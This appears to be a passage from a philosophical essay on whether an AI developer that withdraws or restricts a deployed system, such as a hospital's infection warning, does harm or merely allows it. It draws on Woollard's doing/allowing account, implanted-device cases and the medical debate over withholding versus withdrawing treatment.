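Barry and Øverland would resist calling any of these removals doing harm in the full sense, because no complete causal process connects the agent to the victim. In simple cases, they understand such a process in terms of energy, as when somebody pushes a cart that then hits a person. Woollard replies that this is too narrow, because a donation through internet banking or the words a registrar says to marry a couple can also be part of an unbroken sequence. A command that revokes a hospital's software licence is more like these examples than like a push, so tracing the energy would be an odd way to decide whether it did harm.

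People can also harm someone without taking what is theirs. Schaffer's gunman, who fires by removing a barrier, is a problem for Woollard too. The barrier is part of his own gun, so her account seems to imply that he merely allows the shooting. She responds that the barrier, which holds back a spring, also helps create the threat, because there would be no pressure in the spring without it. She revises her account so that an agent who removes his own barrier does harm if it is part of the harmful sequence.

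This revision matters for systems that do more than give warnings. A hosted system might start a sedative drip that it is supposed to stop after ten minutes. If the developer ends the service after five, the drip keeps running and the patient dies of an overdose. Even if the developer owns the software and all the computers it ran on, the developer would be doing harm, as the gunman does, because its system started the drip.

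### Imposition and what belongs to someone

Woollard connects this analysis to morality through the idea of imposition, roughly one person's intrusion into what properly belongs to another. An agent causally imposes on someone if a sequence of substantial facts leads from the agent's action to an effect on something that belongs to that person, as when the agent pushes a boulder onto Victor. A person in need normatively imposes on an agent if morality requires the agent to use his own body or belongings for that person's sake. For example, a duty to keep one's own car in the boulder's path would normatively impose on the car's owner.

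She argues that nothing belongs to us without some protection against both. A car isn't really mine if other people may take it whenever they need it, or if I must let them use it whenever that would do more good. But owning something doesn't oblige other people to look after it. If you stand next to me in a rainstorm and don't offer me your spare umbrella, you may be unkind, but you don't infringe my authority over my body.

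Woollard replies to Howard-Snyder that the ban on doing harm protects what is ours from other people's behaviour, and the permission to allow harm leaves us free to use what is ours. Rules about the upper and lower halves of the body would serve neither purpose. According to a review of her book *Doing and Allowing Harm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she adds that people could not choose and pursue their own ends if they always had to use their bodies for the greater good. The claim to one's own body is therefore the most secure part of her argument. In her 2013 article, she accepts that our authority over other resources is less important and easier to override.

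Both kinds of protection apply when a developer restricts a system. Requiring the developer to keep its servers running for the hospital would impose on the developer, while disabling a copy the hospital owns would impose on the hospital. Woollard thinks Bob may take his own car to save himself from the snakebite, but may not take Victor's. By analogy, a developer facing bankruptcy might be permitted to end a hosted warning it can no longer afford to run. It would not be permitted to save itself by disabling copies it had already sold, even if the same number of patients would die in both cases.

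Woollard does not think this authority is absolute. My garden still belongs to me even if the council may dig it up to maintain public utilities. Similarly, a developer might be justified in disabling a hospital's copy if it had begun to tell nurses that dangerously ill patients were well. But Woollard insists that the authority must remain in emergencies, since otherwise our bodies and belongings would be ours only when little was at stake. So if criminals are misusing copies sold to other customers, the developer can't justify disabling the hospital's copy merely by calculating that disabling every copy would reduce the total harm.

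Woollard's analysis of sequences is less convincing than the cases it is meant to explain. Blair notes that a man stabbed in the heart dies because blood stops reaching his brain, which is a negative fact. Woollard allows for some cases like this by treating a negative fact as substantial if it contradicts what people normally presuppose, as when a killer sucks the oxygen out of a room. But Blair asks about a place where stabbings are common. The killer still does harm there, even though the death is unsurprising.

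The Notre Dame review gives an example that supports the same conclusion. Peter knows of one cave on Mars that has an air pocket. His enemy Paul is trapped there with an empty oxygen supply, and Peter sucks out the air. Peter clearly does harm, although nobody would normally presuppose that a cave on Mars contained oxygen. These objections make it risky to argue that a developer who withdraws a warning does harm merely because hospitals have come to take it for granted. Users' expectations may be a separate reason not to withdraw the warning, but ownership is a stronger basis for saying that the withdrawal itself does harm.

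### Devices inside the body

A company makes an implanted device and a surgeon provides it, but it is difficult to think of the device as theirs once it is in use. Suppose a manufacturer sends a radio signal that stops a pacemaker, and the patient's heart cannot beat adequately without it. Even if the manufacturer supplied the pacemaker free of charge, it would be absurd for the company to say that it had only stopped helping the patient.

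Doctors face a harder question when a dying patient asks them to switch off an implant. The physician and ethicist Daniel Sulmasy considered this in 2008, mainly for implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. He proposed that ending a treatment is better classified as killing if the treatment has become a "replacement", meaning a part of the patient as a unified whole person, such as a transplanted heart. He didn't think a defibrillator was a replacement, so he classified switching it off, under the proper conditions, as forgoing treatment.

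Sulmasy also discusses L. A. Jansen's rules of thumb, under which the case for treating a device as part of a patient is stronger if the device is inside the body and has been there for a long time. A defibrillator that a patient has had for ten years meets both conditions, so Sulmasy's conclusion about defibrillators must also depend on other considerations.

Thomas Huddle and Amos Bailey, in *Pacemaker Deactivation* (2012), agreed that a pacemaker is not part of the patient's self, but argued that switching it off actively ends the life of a patient who depends on it. In their view, the right to refuse treatment applies to treatment that doctors are still giving, and a permanently implanted pacemaker is a treatment they have already completed. So a patient can't use that right to demand that a doctor reverse its effects. This argument resembles McMahan's point about self-sustaining aid,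 and it doesn't require deciding where the patient's body ends.

Woollard's account also allows a pacemaker to belong to a patient without being part of him, as a parachute belongs to a skydiver, so the device doesn't need to pass Sulmasy's test. Sending the manufacturer's radio signal would then count as doing harm, because the signal removes a barrier that belongs to the patient. The account may also imply, less comfortably, that a doctor who switches off the pacemaker at the patient's request does harm. But the patient's authority over the device includes the authority to consent, so the doctor's act could be much easier to justify than the manufacturer's.

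The Argus II retinal implant shows how little protection ownership may give when a device also needs support. Its maker, Second Sight, sold it to people who had lost their sight to a retinal disease. A camera in a pair of glasses sent signals to electrodes in the eye, which gave users a limited form of artificial vision. The company later ended support while people still had the device in their eyes. If a part failed, they could no longer count on the company to repair or replace it, and they could not simply go to another manufacturer.

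The implants plausibly belonged to these people as fully as any artificial object can. On Woollard's account, the company would have done harm if it had sent a command that disabled the electrodes, whereas by declining to make repairs, it allowed people to lose their artificial vision when a part eventually failed. The company didn't take something of theirs, but they may still have a very serious complaint against it, particularly if it had led them to expect a lifetime of support before they agreed to surgery.

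### Which abilities could belong to users

Few AI systems are inside a person's body, so the claim that their abilities belong to users needs another basis, most obviously purchase. A hospital that buys a permanent licence and keeps the model on its own computer has something very like Victor's car.

Subscriptions are harder to classify. Woollard doesn't require full ownership. She says a car counts as Bob's if he has rented or borrowed it from a neutral third party. A hospital might lease a particular server from a cloud company for three years and install a licensed model on it. If the developer disabled the model in the second year, it would be interfering with something that was the hospital's for the time being.

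Most subscriptions, however, are more like a taxi ride than a car rental. A driver who abandons a paying passenger on a mountain road has wronged him, but the taxi never belonged to the passenger. A hospital that subscribes to a hosted model has usually paid for the model's output, not for the use of a particular machine.

Part of Woollard's later account might seem to erase this difference. Blair reports that the absence of a barrier also counts as part of the harmful sequence if the victim has a claim to the barrier that isn't based on need. A subscriber's claim is based on payment, so ending a paid warning early might be doing harm after all. But by the same reasoning, a lifeguard who leaves his post might be killing the swimmers who had paid for his protection. It seems better to require a claim to a particular thing, such as a net or a copy of a model, rather than just to somebody's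 continued work. Server time doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is the use of a thing that somebody else has to keep running.

Phil Reed and David Hershenov raise a related objection to recent work on pregnancy by Elselijn Kingma and Woollard. In a comment in the University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities* (2026), they point out that someone who pushes a boulder onto a victim harms a person who was independent of them, whereas in pregnancy the one harmed depends on the agent's aid. They deny that an agent can do harm in pregnancy in exactly the same way. A hospital that subscribes to a hosted model also depends on the developer. Even if the hospital's licence is its own property, ending the service differs from pushing a boulder onto a patient.

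The hospital may also have a claim based on customisation. Suppose it supplies ten years of patient records, and the developer uses them to adapt the model to detect infections that the original missed. The adaptation might be stored as a separate file of adjustments that works only with the developer's model. The hospital has a good claim to its records and perhaps to the file, so a developer that deleted them would be taking something that belonged to the hospital.

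But if the developer retires the underlying model, the hospital keeps its file and can't use it. The developer removes only the model, which is its own, so this seems to count as allowing harm on Woollard's account. The hospital could object that the file and the model gave protection only together, and that it had helped to create the barrier as a whole. Her account doesn't cover how to divide a barrier that two parties made jointly.

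The claim is stronger when a company sells an AI feature as part of a device. A woman with a heart condition buys a monitor to wear at home because its AI feature recognises a dangerous rhythm and calls an ambulance. A year later, the manufacturer sends an update that removes the feature, and she dies of an attack that the monitor would have detected. If the software ran on the monitor itself, the manufacturer altered an object that belonged to her, was protecting her and needed nothing more from the company. This is probably the clearest case in which restricting an AI system would be doing harm.

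If the monitor only passed her readings to the manufacturer's servers, the company could have ended the feature without altering anything she owned. On Woollard's account, it would then have allowed her death. The patient might have paid the same price for either monitor without knowing which one she was wearing. It is uncomfortable for this judgment to depend on engineering that the buyer couldn't see, though how the company advertised the feature may give her a further claim against it.

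### Contracts and the effort of integration

A developer can object that its customers agreed to terms of service that let it change or suspend the system. On this view, the hospital only ever had a loan that the developer could end. Woollard's example of the borrowed car doesn't resolve this, because Bob borrows the car from someone neutral, whereas the developer is usually both the lender of the software and the one who takes it back. If Bob lends Victor a car on the condition that he can reclaim it at any time, and reclaims it while the boulder is rolling, he has taken back his own car, though he has behaved terribly unless he had a very good reason.

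Effort doesn't seem to transfer ownership either. The hospital may have spent a year connecting the system to its records, retraining nurses and rewriting its procedures, but somebody who spends a year landscaping a neighbour's garden doesn't come to own the garden. The villagers who live on the interest from someone else's account have also arranged their lives around it, and Woollard still says the money isn't theirs. She thinks the owner may have a responsibility to give them appropriate notice, however. A hospital's investment in a hosted system likewise seems a better argument for a long notice period than for ownership.

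The objection is weaker where it relies on the contract alone. Suppose a pacemaker's contract says that the manufacturer still owns the device and may disable it at any time. The patient falls behind on his payments, the company switches off the pacemaker, and he dies. Hardly anyone would accept that the company had merely taken back its property, even if a court upheld the clause. Woollard says that belonging, in her sense, is a moral concept and that we may need to look beyond the law to decide what belongs to whom. Belonging depends on whether a person has a special say over the current use of a resource, based on some relation to it other than need. A patient who carries a pacemaker that nobody else can use surely has that say, and a clause he couldn't negotiate is poor evidence that he gave it up.

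The heart monitor is similar. Its buyer paid for it, wears it and is the only person it protects, so a term that lets the manufacturer remove any feature may not settle the moral question. But the reply is much weaker for a hospital that uses a hosted model. The same machines may serve thousands of customers, and none has a special say over how the developer uses those machines. Even if we ignore the terms of service, it is hard to find anything in the developer's data centre that belongs to the hospital.

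Separating moral belonging from contracts also creates a difficulty for Woollard. If neither the contract nor the law settles who owns a protection, people may decide by asking whether it was wrong to remove it. That reasoning would be circular, much like the reasoning Persson and Savulescu attribute to McMahan. Woollard accepts that her distinction depends on moral facts about belonging, and she thinks this is appropriate because the distinction is meant to identify intrusions. She doesn't defend a particular theory of what belongs to whom. She says that disputes about whether someone did harm or allowed it are often disagreements about who owns an object.

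A hospital can avoid circular reasoning, as McMahan largely can, if it can point to a plain fact such as a purchase or a copy in its possession. How badly its patients needed the warning isn't enough, because Victor needs a barrier just as badly when the car is Bob's.

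## The view that withholding and withdrawing are morally equal

Many medical ethicists think that if a doctor may decline to start a treatment, she may also stop it once it has begun. If the same is true of software, a hospital that loses its warning system has no stronger complaint than a hospital that never got one. Either hospital's complaint would depend on whether the developer had a good enough reason to leave patients without the system.

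### The equivalence thesis

In *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care*, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012) describe Mr W, an invented patient based on real cases. He arrives at hospital with pneumonia, too breathless and drowsy to say what he wants. The intensive care consultant phones his wife and learns that Mr W has a rapidly worsening neurological disease and probably wouldn't want intensive care. The consultant decides against it, but a junior doctor has misunderstood his instructions and already put Mr W on a ventilator. The consultant would have had no qualms about withholding the ventilator, but he is reluctant to turn it off. Wilkinson and Savulescu ask whether this reluctance is justified.

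According to the equivalence thesis, other things being equal, a doctor may withdraw a treatment if it would have been permissible to withhold it, and may withhold it if it would be permissible to withdraw it. Some defenders of the thesis hold that this is always true, not just usually.

The thesis is about what a doctor may do and leaves open how to classify what she does, so it doesn't settle the dispute between McMahan and his critics Persson and Savulescu. It also implies that if it would be wrong to switch off the hospital's warning, it would have been wrong, in otherwise equal circumstances, never to switch it on. So a developer that uses the thesis to defend a shutdown can't also assume that keeping a product off the market needs no defence.

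The philosopher James Rachels was using the name by 1979 for a claim about killing and letting die. In 1994 Sulmasy and Jeremy Sugarman applied it to the claim about medical treatment, which they argued against. Official guidance already included that claim. In 1983 a US presidential commission on medical ethics concluded, in *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, that whatever justifies not starting a treatment should also justify stopping it. The commission added that the two can be hard to tell apart. If the power fails and nobody works a hand-operated bellows in place of the ventilator, it is unclear whether the staff have stopped one treatment or failed to start another.

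In 1988 a trial began in Missouri over whether to remove the feeding tube that was keeping Nancy Cruzan alive in a vegetative state. In *Nancy Cruzan and the Withhold Versus Withdraw Dilemma*, Colby recalls that he and his colleagues cited the pages on withholding and withdrawing in the commission's report, though he admits he didn't understand at the time how complex the commission's claim was. Professional guidance has mostly been consistent with the commission's view. Wilkinson and Savulescu cite a review of guidelines and decision aids in which 28 of the 29 documents that discussed the matter called withholding and withdrawing ethically or legally equivalent.

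### When the treatment still works

Most of this guidance concerns treatment that no longer does the patient any good. *Burying our mistakes*, a paper on severe brain injury, traces the American and British guidelines to the patient's best interests. If a ventilator would only prolong a patient's death, he loses nothing worth having whether a doctor turns it off or never turns it on.

That reasoning doesn't cover a ventilator that may well save the patient but that the doctor wants for someone else. Stopping is then against the patient's interests, and to defend it, one must also argue that already being on the ventilator gives him no special claim to it. This position goes much further, and a person could accept everything in the 1983 report about futile treatment and still reject it.

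Restrictions on AI systems are usually of this harder kind. The hospital's warning is still protecting patients when the developer ends it for some other reason, perhaps because criminals are misusing the same model. Guidelines about treatment that has stopped working don't help the developer much unless the warning has stopped working too.

Wilkinson and Savulescu make the stronger claim. They imagine an intensive care unit with one free bed when every other unit in the region is full. Two men, North and South, reach the emergency department, and each will die without intensive care. With it, North has a 50% chance of survival and South has a 90% chance. The doctor gives South the bed, and North dies. In a second version, West has a 50% chance and East has a 90% chance. The doctor has already put West on a ventilator and is wheeling him out of the emergency department when East arrives.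 The doctor withdraws treatment from West to make room for East, and West dies.

Of the intensive care doctors in Oxfordshire who were asked about a version of these cases, 83% agreed that South should get the bed in preference to North, even though North would die without it. Only 9% would remove the patient who already had the bed.

### Five arguments for rationing only new patients

One defence of these doctors is that "first come, first served" is fair. The rule is simple and spares doctors from comparing the value of treating different people. The American Thoracic Society has recommended it for intensive care. Wilkinson and Savulescu object that it favours people who are rich or well connected enough to reach hospital sooner. They also think that people who didn't know whether they would be West or East would choose the policy that gave them the best chance of living. If West had a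 1% chance of survival and East a 99% chance, the rule would still give West the bed. This example shows that arriving first can't settle every case, but it might still count for something when the chances are closer.

The doctor treating West also has a conflict of interest, since she is supposed to do her best for him. But the doctor who turned North away weighed one patient against another, and nobody thinks this made her decision improper. If the treating doctor's relationship with West is the problem, the head of the unit or an off-duty colleague could decide instead.

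Some people fear a slippery slope, in which doctors who are allowed to stop treatment to free a bed begin to discriminate against disabled patients, or even to kill patients whose prospects are poor. Wilkinson and Savulescu answer that doctors could discriminate just as easily when they refuse admission, and that the usual remedy there is to control the criteria for refusing, not to forbid refusals. The two also know of no evidence that rationing admissions has led to involuntary euthanasia.

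Consent seems to explain more of what doctors do. An intensive care doctor can refuse a patient over the phone, and the family may never learn that he was considered for a bed. Before she stops treatment, she usually has to talk to the family, who may object. Wilkinson and Savulescu think the family deserves an explanation in both cases, but they don't think it should be able to veto a rationing decision in either, because the burden would then fall on patients whose relatives are less articulate or less aware of their rights. Software companies are in a similar position. A hospital will notice and complain if it loses a feature, but it may not know about one it never had. Withholding therefore draws fewer objections than withdrawing, but that doesn't make it easier to justify.

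The last argument is that doctors who withdraw treatment to free a bed may be breaking the law. In 2012 Wilkinson and Savulescu knew of no British case that had approved the practice. English law protected a doctor from a charge of negligence if a reasonable body of medical opinion accepted what she did, and hardly any doctors would have accepted this. Wilkinson and Savulescu reply that the question is what the law ought to be. The legal risk is also partly circular, since it deters doctors from a practice that is risky because they avoid it.

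### What the difference costs

If doctors won't stop treating patients whose chances are poor, they have fewer beds for patients whose chances are better. In research that Wilkinson and Savulescu cite, patients refused intensive care had 2.5 times the risk of death of those admitted, after adjusting for how ill they were. By one mid-1990s estimate, lack of access to intensive care beds caused between 2,100 and 2,500 preventable deaths a year in England, about as many as occurred on the roads.

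Most of that results from having too few beds and would happen whatever doctors thought about withdrawal. Wilkinson and Savulescu estimate a much smaller effect from the reluctance itself. Doctors in England and Wales were withdrawing all active treatment from roughly 8,000 intensive care patients a year, and about a quarter of them had been in the unit for more than six days. Deciding one day sooner for that quarter would free about 2,000 bed-days, enough for 400 more patients at an average stay of five days. Since admission lowers the risk of death by about 25 percentage points in suitable patients, this could save up to 100 lives a year.

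This estimate counts patients whose treatment doctors were going to stop anyway, nearly all of whom died, so it doesn't show what would happen if doctors began to remove patients like West. Wilkinson and Savulescu cautiously propose that doctors might withhold or withdraw treatment for lack of resources when the patient has a greater than 90% chance of dying despite it, a condition West wouldn't meet. They also warn against moving patients whenever somebody with slightly better prospects arrives. Prognoses are uncertain, and care would suffer if doctors were constantly comparing their current patients with those waiting for a bed.

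A developer should be similarly cautious if it runs short of computing power. It might protect more patients by using the computers that run one hospital's warning system to serve a larger hospital instead. But if it did this every time a larger hospital applied, no ward could rely on the system.

### Withdrawal aversion and the equivalence test

If doctors have no good reason to find stopping treatment worse than not starting it, a bias might explain why they do. In *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019) propose that this bias is withdrawal aversion, a nonrational preference for withholding treatment over withdrawing it. They relate it to loss aversion and to people's general preference for the status quo. Their explanation fits an experiment described in the 2012 paper, in which 125 American chest physicians were twice as likely to continue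 a treatment of doubtful value that someone else had started as to start it themselves.

Doctors can use the equivalence test to check for the bias. The doctor imagines a second patient with the same illness, prognosis and preferences as her current patient. If she would withhold the treatment from the new patient, she should be prepared to withdraw it from the current one.

For example, Theo, a six-month-old boy, starts a scarce and very expensive drug for a genetic disorder. A month later he stops breathing and suffers a brain injury that makes him ineligible for public funding. His doctors would not have started the drug if the injury had come first, but they are reluctant to stop it. Another baby with the same disorder and injury would be refused funding under the policy. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the doctors should be willing to stop Theo's treatment too.

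The test is good at exposing people who treat the two patients differently and can't say why, but it can't refute someone who has a reason. A doctor might think that Theo has a claim to the drug because he is already on it, and that the newcomer lacks that claim. Lars Ursin, whose article Wilkinson and colleagues were answering, holds a view of this sort, based partly on the plans patients make around a treatment.

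Wilkinson and colleagues accept four circumstances in which withholding and withdrawing can differ:

- **Prognosis.** A patient's chances may have changed since treatment began. Often this favours withdrawing over withholding, because the doctor has seen how the patient responds.
- **Preference.** A patient or family may accept one and not the other. Their preference matters when the decision is mainly about the patient's own interests, but it isn't decisive when the treatment is scarce.
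- **Ownership.** A patient may come to own a thing that the health service has given her, such as an artificial leg or a pair of spectacles. She doesn't come to own a ventilator or future supplies of a drug.
- **Bodily integrity.** Doctors who removed a pacemaker from an unwilling patient would have to restrain and sedate him, and declining to implant one involves nothing like that.

They don't regard any of these cases as a counterexample, because other things are not equal in them. The exception for ownership is close to Woollard's view and would protect the hospital that bought a copy of the model for its basement. The exception for bodily integrity covers fewer cases than it seems to, because a manufacturer can stop a pacemaker by radio without physically restraining the patient.

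### What clinicians and the public think

Clinicians have often disagreed with the guidelines. In surveys that Wilkinson and Savulescu collected, 37% of 148 Swedish intensive care staff in 1992 saw no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing. In the mid-1990s the figure was 20% among British nurses and between 30% and 40% among American doctors and nurses. A large study of doctors who treat newborns in ten European countries, published in 2000, found between 21% and 54%. Wilkinson and Savulescu's own survey of 49 doctors in Oxfordshire in 2010 found 39%.

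Newer results vary more. Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, report that 89% of respondents saw no ethical difference. But they got only 55 complete answers from the 360 physicians they sent the questionnaire to, and they asked only about children. Their respondents were too different from those behind the 1992 Swedish figure for a comparison to show that opinion has shifted. In *Attitudes, beliefs, and practices toward end-of-life care among physicians in sub-Saharan Africa*, only 21% of physicians agreed that the two are equivalent, while 47% thought ethicists were coming to agree on this, so at least a quarter didn't accept a view they believed ethicists were converging on.

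Members of the public don't simply share the doctors' reluctance. In a Croatian survey, *Attitudes about withholding or withdrawing life-prolonging treatment, euthanasia, assisted suicide*, 19.8% agreed with withholding treatment in general from dying people in unbearable suffering, and 14.4% agreed with withdrawing all of it. The gap is small, and the word "all" may account for some of it. Rydvall and Lynöe (2008), in *Withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment*, gave Swedish doctors and members of the public the same case of a severely ill patient. Of the doctors, 82.3% would withhold treatment, compared with 40.2% of the public. This suggests that doctors' views of what is acceptable are a poor guide to their patients' views, though it doesn't test the equivalence thesis.

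*Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding* is more directly relevant, because it deals with a health system's decisions to stop paying for a treatment. People judged withholding more problematic than withdrawing in four of eleven circumstances, and withdrawing more problematic in two. This is possibly because patients who start a treatment find out whether it works. Health systems often treat withdrawing as the more problematic of the two. Strand, Sandman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Withdrawing or withholding treatments in health care rationing* that when health systems refuse to fund a new treatment, they sometimes add a "grandfather clause" that lets existing patients continue. Software companies do something similar when they close a feature to new customers but keep it available to existing ones.

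These surveys don't show why people answer as they do. A nurse who says that stopping is worse may be thinking of the family at the bedside, or of patients who were getting better. In that case she isn't rejecting the thesis, which applies only when such factors are equal.

### Experiments on removing a barrier

Psychological experiments can control the details more tightly. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether ordinary people treat removing a barrier as a separate category, as Barry and Øverland had argued they should. They ran three online experiments with 240 participants each. Each participant read one short story about John and Tom. In every version, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom, who is at the bottom. In some versions John pushes the cart. In others he takes away a rock that would have stopped it, or doesn't put a rock in its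 way. The researchers also varied whether John knew that Tom would be injured and could easily have avoided it, or had no way of knowing.

When participants could choose only between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", they were divided about the rock. If John removed it knowingly, 63% called this doing harm, but only 20% did so if he was innocent. A second group could also choose "enabling harm", and a third group rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom:

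| What John did | Did he know? | Doing | Allowing | Enabling | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | Yes | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushed the cart | No | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Removed the rock | Yes | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removed the rock | No | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Did not place a rock | Yes | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Did not place a rock | No | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.63 |

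Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should recognise three categories instead of two. The compensation ratings are the best evidence for this. Participants treated a man who knowingly removed the rock much like one who pushed the cart, and a man who removed it innocently much like one who failed to help.

The classifications are less convincing. Only 30 people read each version, and those who read about the knowing removal split almost evenly between the three labels. More than half of those who read that John innocently pushed the cart called this enabling harm, although pushing is supposed to be the plainest example of doing harm. Some participants may have chosen "enabling" because it sounded less like an accusation.

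For a developer, the more serious limitation is that participants weren't told who put the rock there. John might be removing protection that he provided or that someone else did, and McMahan's and Woollard's accounts depend on that difference. A participant who imagined that the rock was part of the hillside was judging someone more like an intruder than a developer ending its own service. And even if people think John owes Tom more after knowingly removing a rock than after knowingly failing to place one, they might still think he needs an equally good reason for either.

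Wilkinson and colleagues try to bring intuitions and theory into agreement by revising whichever is weaker, and they think that here the intuition should be revised. They point out that moral intuitions can change a great deal. In 1983 half of the British public thought that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong, and thirty years later 22% did. This is a good reason not to treat a survey as proof that withdrawing aid is worse than withholding it. But it doesn't show that this particular intuition is mistaken. Calling the intuition loss aversion doesn't show that either, because people sometimes do lose more when help ends than when it never comes.

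### Reluctance to start, and time-limited trials

The best practical argument for the thesis is that doctors may decide not to start a treatment if they expect to find it very hard to stop. The 1983 commission heard testimony that this was happening with newborn babies. Aggressive treatment greatly helped a few extremely premature babies but prolonged the lives of many others to no purpose. Some doctors, afraid that they wouldn't be able to stop in the hopeless cases, were slower to begin vigorous treatment for any of these babies, including those it would have saved.

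A time-limited trial avoids this. The doctor might offer 48 or 72 hours of intensive care, on the understanding that she will stop unless the patient clearly responds. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on the goals and the signs that would lead the doctor to stop. The patient gets a chance he might not otherwise have had, and the doctor bases her decision on how he responded.

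AI developers could apply the same idea to staged release, in which they give an ability to a few users before giving it to many. Suppose the hospital's developer believes the infection warning will save lives but worries that false alarms will exhaust the nurses. If it thought it would be wrong ever to switch the warning off again, it might keep it off. Instead, it could enable the warning on four wards for ninety days and tell the hospital beforehand what rate of false alarms or missed infections would end the trial. The nurses would continue their usual checks so that they didn't lose the habit before anyone knew whether the warning was worth keeping.

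This differs from a clause in the terms of service that lets the developer suspend anything at any time. A patient in a time-limited trial knows what the doctors are looking for and when they will decide, while a hospital that has only the general clause knows neither and can't plan for the day the warning stops.

A developer also cannot excuse a withdrawal by building in an expiry date. Wilkinson and Savulescu discuss ventilators with timers, designed for patients who follow a strict reading of Jewish law that forbids doctors from any physical intervention that hastens death. The timer turns the ventilator off, and the doctors may then decide not to restart it. They compare this to an invented pump that gives a patient a lethal injection every 24 hours unless somebody deactivates it. The staff would not be excused because they had only failed to press a button, and the decision to use such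 a pump would itself need justification.

The comparison with medicine has limits. The main risks of a trial in intensive care fall on the patient, who may also benefit. If a developer tries out an ability that helps people find weaknesses in computer networks, the risks fall largely on strangers, and ending the trial won't undo a break-in. The developer also can't roll back the ability once people can download and run their own copies of the system. And doctors' reluctance to start treatment is poor evidence that AI companies are reluctant to release abilities. A company competing for customers may be more tempted to release an ability too early, and a stated right to roll back could increase that temptation.

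### Whether the thesis is too abstract

Some bioethicists object to the method of comparing two acts that differ only in whether treatment has begun. They draw on practice theory, a group of approaches in social theory that explain people's actions through the shared practices those actions are part of. They argue that withdrawing treatment is more than the moment when a doctor turns off a machine, just as the Tour de France is more than its final sprint.

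These critics argue that in a real hospital, the decision to withdraw treatment often takes days or weeks and involves the family, several kinds of staff, and sometimes lawyers. Doctors often decide to withhold treatment within minutes, in an emergency, when the patient is unconscious and nobody knows what he would have wanted. The care that follows also differs. The critics conclude that other things are never really equal, so a thesis about cases where they are equal is of little use to clinicians. They accept that the bare difference between an act and an omission has no moral significance, but deny that this general point can settle what to do in a practice as complicated as medicine.

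The exceptions that Wilkinson and colleagues allow make this objection more pressing. If every difference that matters means other things aren't equal, the thesis could be true and still almost never apply.

The best reply is that near-identical cases of withholding and withdrawing do occur. A ventilator tube sometimes comes loose by accident. If the staff would feel free to leave it off but would never have taken it off themselves, whether the patient lives depends on whether the tube slips, even though the day, the family and the prognosis are the same. In one real case, the parents of a premature baby called Andrew wrote that his doctors wouldn't take him off his respirator but had to hope that he would come off it by accident, so that they could leave him off. It is hard to see how any fact about medical practice could make that a sensible way to decide.

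The thesis is also useful when other things aren't equal, because it makes people identify the difference. If withdrawing treatment is more acceptable when the family has had a week to talk, then time and discussion matter, and doctors should also provide them before withholding treatment whenever they can. But the critics are right that the thesis gives no guidance on how to stop. Medicine has customs about whom to consult and how to care for a patient after treatment stops. Software companies have few comparable customs, and a developer may spend months deciding to retire a model without consulting any of the nurses who use it.

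### The test in the hospital case

Suppose the developer is thinking of switching off the warning at St Anne's, an invented hospital that has used it for a year. To apply the equivalence test, it imagines that a second hospital with the same kinds of patients and staffing asks for the warning tomorrow. If the developer would supply the second hospital, it has no good reason to cut off St Anne's. If it would refuse because criminals are using the model to attack hospital networks, the same reason applies to St Anne's. But if it would refuse only because it has no engineers free to install the system, that gives it no reason to stop a system that is already running.

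A hospital that is new to the alerts isn't similar enough to St Anne's, where the nurses have had a year to get used to them. So suppose the second hospital spent the same year using identical alerts from a rival company, which went bankrupt last night. Its nurses have the same habits, and its patients are in the same danger this morning. The only remaining difference is that St Anne's got its alerts from this developer.

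Under the equivalence thesis, the developer may switch off the warning at St Anne's if it may turn the other hospital away. Many people will still feel that the developer owes more to St Anne's. Since the patients' needs and the nurses' habits are the same at both hospitals, the explanation would have to be something that passed between the developer and St Anne's, such as a promise, or the fact that the developer would be taking back a warning it had already provided.

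## The view that expectations and earlier allocations make withdrawal harder to justify

The developer may need a better reason to cut off St Anne's than to turn away the hospital whose supplier went bankrupt, because it has already given St Anne's the warning and let it make plans. This could be true even if switching off the warning, like turning a hospital away, only allows harm rather than doing it.

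Someone who holds this middle view can agree with McMahan that a developer that ends its own hosted service lets harm happen, and with Wilkinson and Savulescu that a doctor may sometimes take a ventilator from one patient to save another. They reject only the claim that withdrawing aid needs no stronger reason than withholding it.

### Plans and responsibility

Lars Ursin defends a version of this view in *Withholding and Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2019). He concludes that withholding and withdrawing are not in general ethically equivalent, and he wants medical bodies to rewrite their guidelines accordingly. He rejects the idea that doctors and nurses who see a difference need to be taught otherwise, since their judgement may be sound. In a follow-up, *Withholding Versus Withdrawing Treatment* (2019), he argues that guidelines should leave out "theoretical equivalence".

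Ursin assumes that health workers widely see a moral difference between withholding and withdrawing, which may not be true everywhere. In the small Swedish survey by Ahlerup and colleagues, 78% of the physicians who answered rejected the statement that withholding is more ethical than withdrawing. But Ursin also gives arguments that don't depend on how many doctors agree with him. Wilkinson and colleagues set out these arguments and try to answer them.

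He thinks letting something happen differs morally from actively causing it, and he appears to count withdrawal as causing. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that many ethicists and most legal systems class both withholding and withdrawing as omissions, which is why doctors in many countries may withdraw life support but may not give a lethal injection. Even if stopping a treatment did cause death more directly than withholding it, they don't see why this should affect who gets a scarce drug. The middle view doesn't need this argument, because it doesn't require withdrawal to be an act of harming.

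Ursin's point about autonomy supports the middle view more. By the time doctors withdraw a treatment, he argues, the patient "has attached further activities and life paths" to it, so losing it restricts his freedom more than never getting it would have. For example, a dialysis patient might have moved house to be near the clinic. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that such plans don't count against the equivalence thesis, which applies only when other things are equal. They add that an unconscious adult or a baby has no plans that arose from starting treatment, and that rationing always frustrates somebody's wishes.

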